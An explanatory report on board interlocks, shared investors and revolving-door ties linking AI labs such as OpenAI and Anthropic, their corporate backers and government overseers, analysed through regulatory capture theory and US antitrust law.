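# Personal and Financial Ties Between AI Labs, Investors and Regulators, and Their Effects on Oversight

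## Ties between AI labs, investors and regulators, and what regulatory capture means

Frontier labs are the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the West are OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google's London-based DeepMind; DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are among the leaders in China. The people who run these companies, the people who finance them and the officials who oversee them often have links to one another. For example, a lab's director may be a partner in a fund that backs the lab, and an official who tests models may have helped to build them a year earlier. Scholars have long asked whether links like these change the way governments treat industries such as railways, airlines, banks and telephone companies. They use the term regulatory capture for cases where regulators come to serve the industry they oversee instead of the public.

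### The labs, their backers and their overseers

Frontier models cost so much to train that most labs rely on outside money. Much of it comes from larger technology companies that also sell computing power to the labs. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google in Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia in several labs. Google is also Anthropic's competitor, as well as its shareholder and supplier. Venture capital funds and the sovereign wealth funds of Gulf states hold stakes in labs too. Asset managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard own shares in the listed technology companies on behalf of ordinary savers.

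Of the public bodies that oversee general-purpose AI models in the US, the EU and the UK, only the European Commission has strong powers written specifically for such models. It supervises them through its AI Office under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its availability on the market or withdraw it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

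The nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that tests models under voluntary agreements with the labs. CAISI cannot license a model, fine a lab or veto a release. It began as a safety institute, and its remit was later changed. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) lists that change among recent swings in US policy, along with the replacement of Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main AI order, by the deregulatory Executive Order 14179. Other parts of government have stronger powers. Another arm of the Commerce Department runs export controls, which can restrict who receives advanced chips and models. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices in AI, as it can in other industries. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents,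 or face civil penalties.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research body inside the government's science and technology department. It tests models by agreement with the labs and cannot compel them to take part. Legal powers over AI in Britain belong to the existing regulators for competition, data protection and other fields.

Much of the rest depends on the labs' voluntary safety commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates these as failing on legitimacy, because the labs define the risks, choose the criteria and interpret the results themselves. Personal ties probably matter more because formal powers are weak. An evaluator that cannot compel a lab to share an unreleased model needs the lab's goodwill to see it, and having a former colleague at the lab is one way to get that goodwill.

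### Four kinds of tie

A tie is a link between two people or organisations through a board seat, an investment, a job move or an advisory post.

A board interlock exists when one person sits on the boards of two companies, or when an investor places a different representative on each board. An investment gives the investor a financial interest in the company's success, and economists call it common ownership when one investor holds stakes in competing companies. The revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between a government body and the companies it oversees. People who move may keep friends, habits of thought and sometimes shares from their former employer. Advisory posts create looser ties, since an executive can often advise a minister without leaving the company. The US government appoints some outside experts as special government employees, who serve 130 days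 or fewer in a year under lighter ethics rules than full-time staff.

These ties form a network, and some of the connections are indirect and easy to miss. Suppose a venture capitalist sits on the board of lab A. Her fund also owns part of lab B, and one of the fund's former partners now advises a ministry. Nobody has moved from a lab to the government, so a register of such moves would list nothing. Yet the ministry is connected to both labs through the fund. A map of these connections shows only opportunities for influence. It represents a ten-year-old job and a current shareholding each as a single line, though they differ in strength.

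### What counts as capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture begins with the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state has a power to coerce that companies lack, and Stigler listed four uses of it that an industry might want: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures that affect substitute and complementary products, and fixed prices. An industry usually prefers control over entry to cash, because new entrants would claim a share of any subsidy. Industries can win these favours against the interest of most voters because each firm has enough at stake to organise, while each voter has too little at stake to study the matter.

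Stigler's best evidence came from the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. Railways feared trucks most on short hauls. If the railways had shaped the limits, states with short rail hauls should have had the strictest ones, and they did. Across 48 states, the average length of rail hauls, the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads together accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese give another explanation, which they take from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Long rail hauls may be more common in thinly populated states, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about safety could have set much the same limits.

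*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviewed the research that followed and gave the term a wide and a narrow sense. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes both. In the wide sense, capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does. In the narrow sense, capture is when regulated monopolies "end up manipulating the state agencies that are supposed to control them". The wide sense covers almost every successful lobbying visit, so it is not much use for diagnosing capture.

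The same review describes a three-tier model of the problem. A legislature sets the goals, an agency monitors the firm, and the firm knows more about its own costs than either. When the agency learns something the firm wants to hide, the firm will pay for its silence, up to the amount the firm gains from concealment. The legislature can counter this by making honest reporting worth at least as much to the agency as the firm's payment, or by writing rules that leave the firm less to gain from hiding information. The model also describes an AI evaluator's position fairly well if "dangerous capabilities" replaces "costs".

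The strictest definition is the one by Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Regulation is captured, on their account, when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interest, and when the industry's own intent and action brought this about. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to supply:

- a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning an account of what the public interest requires that evidence or argument could overturn;
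- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent on the industry's part, strong enough to explain a good portion of the shift.

Even defining the public interest is difficult for frontier AI. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from statutes that have survived challenge in court. This works tolerably in the EU, which has the AI Act. Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier models, so critics of American policy have to define and defend their own account of what good policy would have been. A bad outcome would not settle the question either, because it does not prove that the policy was bad when officials chose it. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) makes this point about the deregulation of banks before 2007, which had plausible arguments in its favor at the time.

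Policy shifts are easier to find, such as the replacement of Executive Order 14110 and the re-scoping of CAISI. But both followed a presidential election, and Carpenter and Moss think deregulation that voters have endorsed is less likely to be capture than deregulation that starts inside an agency. Calling either change capture would require evidence that labs or investors pushed for it and that their push made a real difference.

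Proof of that kind is rare in any industry. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to see things more as the railroads did as it aged. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted it. The American case that comes closest to passing their test is the Civil Aeronautics Board. Stigler reported that the board had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even there, they find it hard to prove that the airlines caused the policy. They accept that such a strict test will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are currently the more common error.

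Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced both it and the agency. This distinction matters in the dispute over AI-specific laws. Dickinson cites the danger of capture as a reason not to write any and to rely on general law, such as fraud and negligence law. Carpenter and Moss object to that inference in general: if most capture is weak, removing the rules throws away benefits that the public still receives. Removing rules also would not always thwart the industry, since capture can loosen rules as well as shut out rivals.

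### How a tie could reach a decision

A tie could plausibly sway an official in four ways, and each should leave different evidence.

The hope of a future job is the most familiar route to regulatory capture. A company cannot openly promise a job in return for leniency, and an official could not enforce the promise if it did. De Chiara and Schwarz, in a game-theoretic paper on the revolving door, show how hiring former regulators removes the need for such a promise. Each hire is public, so officials still in office can infer that the firm is eager to reward lenient regulators and will keep doing so. If this route matters, leniency should appear before an official leaves and should favour the firms that hire former regulators.

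Companies may also capture regulators through access to officials and control of what those officials know. Agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and the legal scholar Wendy Wagner coined the term "information capture" for the advantage that well-resourced parties gain by submitting complex material in bulk. This is a reasonable concern for AI because the labs hold most of the relevant facts. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in 2,664 substantial comments that organisations and individuals had sent to US federal agencies in 40 AI-related proceedings, using a language model to extract every citation. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than other comments of equal length, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The paper found little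 support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

That result deserves some weight, but it concerns public comments, the one channel that requires no tie to regulators. A private briefing, a phone call to a former colleague or early access to a model leaves no entry in a public docket. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry exerts influence in the United States. The experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, information management in nine and the industry's social status in seven. These informed impressions show which channels to examine, but they do not measure how much any channel achieves.

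Influence can also work through a shared outlook, without any promise or new information. Kwak calls this cultural capture and divides it into identity, status and relationships. Regulators tend to adopt the positions of people they see as their own kind, look up to, or know socially. The psychology behind this is fairly solid. In one experiment that Kwak cites, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. In another, players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the experimenters had in effect assigned the labels at random. Kwak also describes a visit to a large financial institution in 2010 by the team setting up a new consumer protection bureau. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied,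 "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the institution's regulator.

Findings about platoons and quizzes may not carry over to AI policy. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them, and that nobody has good data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. Carpenter and Moss count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if firms deliberately set out to produce it, for their own benefit and at the public's expense. That condition is especially hard to meet in AI policy. Officials who sincerely came to believe in light regulation on their own would not count as captured, however much the labs gained.

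A financial stake is the simplest way for a tie to influence an official. An official who owns $400,000 of shares in a lab gains $40,000 from a decision that raises the lab's value by 10%. This is a conflict of interest whether or not the money affects the decision. If it does, the official would probably favour only that company and stop after selling the shares. A decision corrupted by such a stake might not count as regulatory capture, because the lab may have done nothing to influence it. It would be self-dealing by the official, and rules against self-dealing can apply regardless of the industry's intent.

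### Expertise, and the limits of what a tie can prove

A much less sinister explanation for these ties is that governments need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for a lab or taken its money. Dickinson cites a 2025 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise", which uncompetitive pay makes harder to fix. An agency that turned away everyone with such ties would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it would probably also know less and so depend even more on what the labs chose to tell it.

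The same ties can give a regulator expertise and also lead to its capture. In *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, Tai builds a formal model in which an industry spends money to shift a regulator's preferences. Some of that spending buys only influence, but the rest also produces information that improves the regulation. The industry produces more of this information when it has some chance of winning the regulator over, so a regulator whom nobody could influence might end up with worse rules. Expertise and capture should still affect the behavior of officials from the labs differently. Expertise should lead them to find more faults in AI models, including those of their former employers, while capture should lead them to go easy on the companies they came from or hope to join.

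A simple comparison of officials with and without ties cannot distinguish between these accounts, because people tend to form ties with those who already share their views, a tendency sociologists call homophily. Suppose that 50 of 100 officials believe in light regulation and 50 in strict regulation. Labs appeal more to people who share their views, so 40 of the first group have worked at one, compared with 10 of the second. If everyone votes according to beliefs they held before their first job, 80% of those who worked at a lab will vote for light rules, compared with 20% of the rest. The gap is 60 percentage points even though working at a lab changed no one's vote.

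Ties can also result from ordinary hiring. If nine in ten qualified candidates have worked at a lab, an agency that hires purely on skill will draw about nine in ten of its technical staff from labs. Many ties are therefore to be expected in a small, specialised field, with or without capture. Better evidence would come from comparing the same official before and after a tie forms or ends, or comparing officials with similar views and training who differ only in the tie.

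## People who sit on more than one board

Directors appoint a company's chief executive, approve its largest decisions and see its confidential plans. A person who sits on the boards of two rival companies learns the plans of both and owes loyalty to both. US law has restricted this since 1914, mainly to protect competition. A lab director who also advises the government faces no comparable ban but is subject to conflict-of-interest rules, which are applied case by case.

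### Counting shared directors

Two boards can interlock directly, when one person sits on both, or indirectly, when the same investor has representatives on each. Observers can also link boards more loosely. They attend board meetings and usually read the same papers as directors but have no vote.

Suppose labs A and B compete, and cloud company C sells computing power to both. Bilal and Chen are partners in the same venture fund.

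| Person | Lab A | Lab B | Cloud company C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Director | Director | – |
| Bilal | Director | – | – |
| Chen | – | Director | Director |
| Dora | Observer | – | Director |

To count the directors that two companies share, write 1 for each director's seat and 0 for anything else, multiply the two entries in each row, and add up the results. For A and B this gives (1×1) + (1×0) + (0×1) + (0×0) = 1, and the one shared director is Ana. The totals grow under wider definitions:

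| Pair | Same director on both boards | Adding the fund's partners | Adding observers as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All pairs | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The same four people therefore produce two links or five, so any figure for how common interlocks are depends heavily on the definition used.

### What Section 8 forbids

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies at the same time. The ban is "per se", meaning that the government does not have to show that the companies colluded or that prices rose, and the companies cannot defend the arrangement by pointing to its benefits (Miles, Lemley and Van Loo, *Anticompetitive Directors*, 2025). In 2025 the rule applied to companies with more than $51.4 million in assets. It exempted companies with less than $5.14 million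 in sales, and pairs whose competing business came to less than 2% of their sales. The leading labs are far above these thresholds.

In the example, Ana's seats at A and B are illegal. Chen's seats at B and C are legal as long as C is only a supplier, because Section 8 does not cover buyers and sellers. This distinction is hard to apply in AI, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft both supply the labs and compete with them. Courts also disagree about whether a subsidiary's competitors automatically count as its parent company's competitors, which could matter for a director of Google's parent, Alphabet.

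The position of Bilal and Chen is less clear. In the 1970s a federal court in Ohio called it a "novel theory" that a bank could sit on two boards through its employees, and wanted a full examination of how much control the bank had over them. A 2003 decision accepted the theory when the directors act as agents of the same investment firm. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department both endorse it, but the law remains unsettled. Dora's case is even harder because the statute names only directors and officers.

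Companies have usually faced little penalty for breaking the rule. Enforcers tend to close a case once the director resigns, and the company keeps whatever it gained in the meantime. The government filed fewer than 25 cases in the law's first 50 years. In a well-known modern case, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, left Apple's board in 2009 after the FTC challenged the overlap.

### How common interlocks are

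Miles and colleagues also made the broadest count of interlocks so far. Earlier studies had covered only listed companies, but Miles and colleagues used data from PitchBook, a firm that tracks investments, on 75,028 public and private companies with an office in North America. They found 1,777 cases of one person sitting on the boards of two direct competitors, involving 2,309 companies, or 3.1% of the total. The article's introduction gives 2,309 as the number of cases, but its results table shows that this is the number of companies.

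Many directors were missing from the data. PitchBook listed an average of 3.5 per company, while even small publicly traded companies in the US have about eight. Among the 21,294 companies with at least five known directors, 1,730 shared a director with a competitor, or 8.1%, the study's best-known figure. (Lemley and Van Loo's *Overlapping Directors as a Competition Problem* wrongly pairs the 8.1% with the figure of 2,309 when summarizing the study.) Links through an investor's representatives were more common, at 9.9%, and 13.4% of these companies had at least one of the two kinds of link. In information technology, 9.5% shared a director and 16.9% had either kind of link.

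The 8.1% can't be read as the share of companies that break the law, because PitchBook's board lists include observers and advisory board members, and the study lacked revenue figures for about a third of the companies with five or more known directors.

The definition of a competitor is also rough. PitchBook's staff tag competitors by hand and add lists from another company, along with search data such as the names that a search engine suggests after "Uber vs.". PitchBook's method is proprietary, so Miles and colleagues could not check the results. They also treated two companies as competitors when only one was on the other's list. A start-up that regards Google as its main rival therefore counts as Google's competitor, even if Google does not regard it as one. This probably overstates the overlap in AI, where many small companies could name OpenAI as a rival. The missing directors lower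 the count, and it is hard to say which error is larger.

The study's best contribution may be its data on who employs these directors. In 36% of the direct interlocks, the shared director worked for an investor that had funded both competitors. Such an investor gains little when one of its companies takes customers from the other, but would gain if they competed less hard.

Other research that Miles and colleagues cite suggests that shared directors do affect how companies behave. Herrera-Caicedo, Jeffers and Prager found that the probability of collusion between two firms rises from 1.2% to about 13% when they share directors or officers. Firms inclined to collude might also choose to share directors, so the interlock may not cause all of that increase. Barone, Schivardi and Sette have more convincing evidence from Italy, where interest rates on bank loans fell after the law forced banks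 to give up their interlocks. Begley, Haslag and Weagley found that fewer employees move between two firms once they share a director, which would matter in AI because labs compete hard for a small number of researchers. These studies all concern competition, and none measures whether companies with shared directors get easier treatment from regulators.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and the 2024 warning

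OpenAI once had the kind of overlaps that worry antitrust enforcers. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. In 2022 he also co-founded Inflection, a rival lab. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023, citing possible conflicts with his venture firm's investments in companies that built on OpenAI's models. Inflection released its chatbot two months later, so the two labs had barely competed for customers while he was at both. Section 8 applies only once companies earn revenue in the same market, which is late for an industry where labs raise hundreds of millions of dollars before they have a product.

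Microsoft gained an observer seat at OpenAI after the board fired and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. In April 2024, Andrew Forman, a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, said the department was "on the lookout for AI competitors sharing board members". According to Bloomberg's *DOJ Is Scrutinizing Rival AI Companies That Share Board Members* (2024), the department had by then undone or prevented interlocks involving at least two dozen companies, and antitrust authorities in the UK and the EU were reviewing Microsoft's ties to OpenAI.

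Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. It said it was leaving because OpenAI's new board had made good progress, but the timing suggests that antitrust pressure also played a part. In a January 2025 report, the FTC identified problems with a director sitting on both companies' boards. That month, in a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the FTC and the Justice Department argued that Section 8 of the Clayton Act can apply to observers too.

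### Who sits on the boards now

OpenAI has two boards, one for OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models, and one for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The table combines the list on that page with the appointments the Foundation announced in July and September 2026.

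| Person | Foundation | Group | Links to government, finance and other AI firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor | Chair | Chair | Chief executive of Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents; former co-chief executive of Salesforce |
| Sam Altman | Director | Director | OpenAI's chief executive; former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Director | Chief executive of Quora, whose Poe service offers models from several labs |
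| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Director | Director | Former head of the Gates Foundation; in 2024, a science adviser to the US president |
| Paul Nakasone | Director | Director | Retired general; former head of the National Security Agency |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Director | Director | Head of Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm that BlackRock owns |
| Nicole Seligman | Director | Director | Former president of Sony Entertainment |
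| David Vélez | Director | Director | Founder and chief executive of Nubank, a digital bank |
| Robin Vince | Director | Director | Chief executive of BNY, a financial services company |
| Zico Kolter | Director | Observer | Professor at Carnegie Mellon; co-founder of Gray Swan, an AI security company |
| Paul Christiano | Director | Observer | Adviser at CAISI; former OpenAI researcher |

The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group share nine directors, so only two of the Foundation's eleven directors have no vote at the company they are supposed to supervise. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that this overlap worries AI watchdog groups. If the Foundation had to decide whether the Group's board had failed, most of its directors would be judging themselves. Kolter partly addresses this problem, because he is not on the Group's board and chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security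 Committee, which oversees safety across all of OpenAI. The arrangement was part of a restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI also promised to add a second Foundation-only director within a year, and appears to have done so by appointing Christiano.

Anthropic has one board, and an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director as of October 2026, shortly before the company sold shares to the public. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the trustees.

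| Person | Role | Chosen by | Links to government, finance and other AI firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Director | Common shareholders | Anthropic's chief executive; formerly at OpenAI |
| Daniela Amodei | Director, chair | Common shareholders | Anthropic's president; formerly at OpenAI |
| Yasmin Razavi | Director | Preferred shareholders | Partner at Spark Capital, an investor in Anthropic |
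| Reed Hastings | Director | Trust | Co-founder of Netflix; former director of Microsoft and Facebook |
| Chris Liddell | Director | Trust | White House official in Donald Trump's first term; former Microsoft executive |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director | Trust | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis |
| Vacant since May 2026 | Director | Trust | – |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Trustee, chair | Other trustees | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
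| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | Other trustees | Head of a national security think tank; former adviser to Senator John McCain |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | Other trustees | Former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee | Other trustees | Harvard physicist; member of JASON, which advises the US government on defence |
| Vacant since August 2026 | Trustee | Other trustees | – |

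Nobody appears in both tables, so OpenAI and Anthropic share no directors. Their largest corporate investors have no seats on either board and have to rely on contracts and money for influence. The overlaps most likely to raise a Section 8 question involve smaller companies. Taylor runs Sierra and D'Angelo runs Quora, which both sell AI products, and the statute covers officers as well as directors. Whether either company counts as a competitor of OpenAI would depend on how much of its revenue comes from competing products.

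### Liddell, Bernanke and Christiano

Three appointments in 2026 linked the labs to the US government, and the links differ a good deal in strength.

Anthropic named Liddell a director on 13 February. He had been deputy chief of staff for policy coordination in Trump's first term, which ended five years earlier. He holds no power over AI policy now, but he can offer access. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026) notes that the appointment followed a public quarrel between Anthropic and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and an increase in the company's lobbying. It would be natural for Anthropic to want a director whom Republican officials already knew, though the company cited his governance experience.

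Bernanke became a trustee of Anthropic's trust on 9 July, but he does not sit on the company's board. He left the Federal Reserve in 2014, and the Fed does not oversee AI labs, so his tie to AI regulators is weak. Anthropic describes the trustees as independent. They own no shares in the company and are paid only for their time. Existing trustees choose new ones, but they consult the company first.

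The prospect of a job at Anthropic could weaken a trustee's independence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing public suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But the same incentive worries people when regulators later join the industry, and banning trustees from owning shares does not remove it.

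Christiano's appointment, on 9 September, created the strongest tie. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a director of the Foundation, a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group and a member of the Safety and Security Committee, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. He helps to govern OpenAI while remaining a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the government body that tests the models of OpenAI and other labs. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he left the oversight body of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, when he joined the government in 2024, and that he once lived with Dario Amodei.

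Christiano has promised to recuse himself at CAISI from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusal from all evaluations matters because a harsh report on another lab would help OpenAI, but it also keeps one of CAISI's most experienced people out of its central task. The published wording does not make clear whether "OpenAI-related" includes CAISI's work on standards that affect every lab.

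Christiano could also influence OpenAI. He has spent years warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and he may well make the company more cautious.

### What directors can decide

How much a board seat matters depends on what the board controls, which is complicated at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus filed on 26 October, describes five classes of company stock.

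| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and the co-founders | One vote per share, up to 49.9% of the total |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
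| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The founders' 50.1% and the trust's majority apply to different votes, so they cannot be added together. On a seven-seat board, the trust fills four seats and the founders can decide the other three. On general matters, the founders win even if every other shareholder opposes them. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic completed the offering in November and raised $81.3 billion.

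*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes some limits on the founders' control. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. The trust's share has no expiry date.

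The trust has the formal power to replace most of the board with people who would stand up to the founders, but its position is weaker in practice. It had left one of its four seats empty since May, so in October it had chosen only three of the six directors. As loops points out, the charter then in force has the chief executive break ties. The empty seat therefore removed the trust's majority and gave Dario Amodei the deciding vote if the board split evenly. The trust could end this at any time by choosing a fourth director.

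Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree, and expects the trust to take control only once enough founders have left. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. But they have a right to advance notice of some major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which gives them a chance to act through the directors they elected.

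A count of board seats would therefore be a poor measure of some of these ties. It would include Liddell, who has one of seven votes, but not Bernanke, who helps choose and remove most of the directors, including Liddell.

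## Investors who own parts of rival labs

OpenAI and Anthropic have at least 95 investors in common, though no directors. Venture capital firms used to back one company in a new field, join its board and advise it, and most regarded a stake in a direct competitor as a conflict of interest. When Facebook went public in 2012, for example, the venture firm Accel owned 11.4% of it and had a partner on its board. The AI labs needed far more money than such firms could supply, and the custom of not backing rivals weakened.

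Sound Ventures, talent manager Guy Oseary's firm, was among the first to back both OpenAI and Anthropic. It already owned part of OpenAI when Anthropic approached it in about 2023, so it asked both labs' chief executives for permission to invest. Other firms followed, but about a year later The Information still treated it as notable that Sequoia Capital was investing in Elon Musk's xAI while holding shares in OpenAI. Sequoia has since invested in Anthropic as well. Among the few firms that still pick one lab, Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital have backed OpenAI, and Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst have backed Anthropic.

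### How large the overlap is

In June 2026, WIRED analysed PitchBook's investment data and found roughly 90 investors with money in both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NDTV, they made up almost 42% of OpenAI's investors and almost a third of Anthropic's. In September, The New York Times reported a PitchBook count of at least 95 shared investors, out of roughly 230 in OpenAI and 300 in Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the article, under the title *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*.

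A percentage for the overlap means little without its denominator. The 95 shared investors are 41% of OpenAI's 230 investors and 32% of Anthropic's 300, but 22% of the two labs' combined 435 investors when each shared investor is counted once (230 + 300 − 95).

The count is probably too low, because private investments are hard to track. But it also includes people who bought shares second-hand from employees or early backers and may have no contact with the lab. Almost 30 of the shared investors in WIRED's analysis were private equity firms, hedge funds or wealth managers, which often diversify their investments.

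A bigger problem is that the count gives every investor the same weight. Amazon and Google are two of about 300 investors on Anthropic's list, or less than 1%, but they own 28% of the company.

### Suppliers and rivals as shareholders

Four of the labs' investors also sell them cloud computing or chips, and three of the four sell competing AI models.

| Company | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic | Other roles |
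| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025, probably less now | $5 billion committed in 2025, plus shares bought at the November 2026 listing | Cloud supplier; sells its own models |
| Amazon | About 5% | 14.6%, without votes | Cloud and chip supplier; sells its Nova models |
| Google | Size not reported | 13.4%, without votes | Cloud and chip supplier; sells its Gemini models |
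| Nvidia | $30 billion investment announced in February 2026 | $10 billion committed in 2025, plus $10 billion at the listing | Chip supplier |

The Anthropic percentages come from the company's final prospectus, as reported in Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). At the offering price of $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Suppliers bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the listing, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, and Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought the rest.

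The OpenAI figures are less certain. 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026) puts Microsoft's stake after OpenAI's restructuring at about 27%, then worth about $135 billion. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) later announced $110 billion of new investment, which valued the company at $730 billion before the new money. If Microsoft bought none of those shares, its stake would have shrunk to 27% × 730/840, or about 23.5%. The Amazon estimate comes from the Financial Times, as cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. The New York Times article lists Google as a shareholder in both labs but doesn't give the size of its OpenAI stake.

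Contracts limit some of these holdings. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, reports that Google's share of Anthropic is capped at 15%. Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into shares, but only while its stake is at or below 12%. Amazon chose not to waive that limit for the listing, though full conversion would have given it 23.6% of the company. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, suspects that big technology companies avoid controlling stakes only because control would raise concerns. That may be part of the reason, but Anthropic's founders also had reason to keep votes away from a competitor.

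Amazon and Google also receive money from Anthropic. They have put roughly $51 billion into the company, including Google's purchase at the listing. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by 2033, whether or not it uses the computing power. The promised spending is about 4.5 times the investment, so as suppliers the two companies may care more about Anthropic's demand for computing power than about its share price. Sales of Anthropic's model, Claude, through cloud marketplaces made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the cloud companies keep a fee on those sales.

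Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A lab that depends on another company for computing, sales and capital has to listen to it, whether or not that company has voting rights.

### What the FTC found in the contracts

The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) gives the fullest account of the rights attached to such stakes. The commission had ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over contracts and internal documents about three partnerships, and its staff studied material up to September 2024.

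All three partnerships gave the cloud company a large financial interest in the lab and required the lab to spend much of the investment on that company's cloud. Staff called this "circular spending". Internal documents suggested that several of the cloud companies saw their investments and cloud deals as linked, though at least one company had said publicly that its own were separate. One company noted that it risked little, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if the lab ran out of money.

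The investors also got information, and at least one had advance notice of important decisions at the lab. One looked at weekly revenue trends, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. An internal document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into the future needs of AI infrastructure. In at least one case, the lab could not release a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. A cloud company with rights like these may well learn about a new model before any public evaluator.

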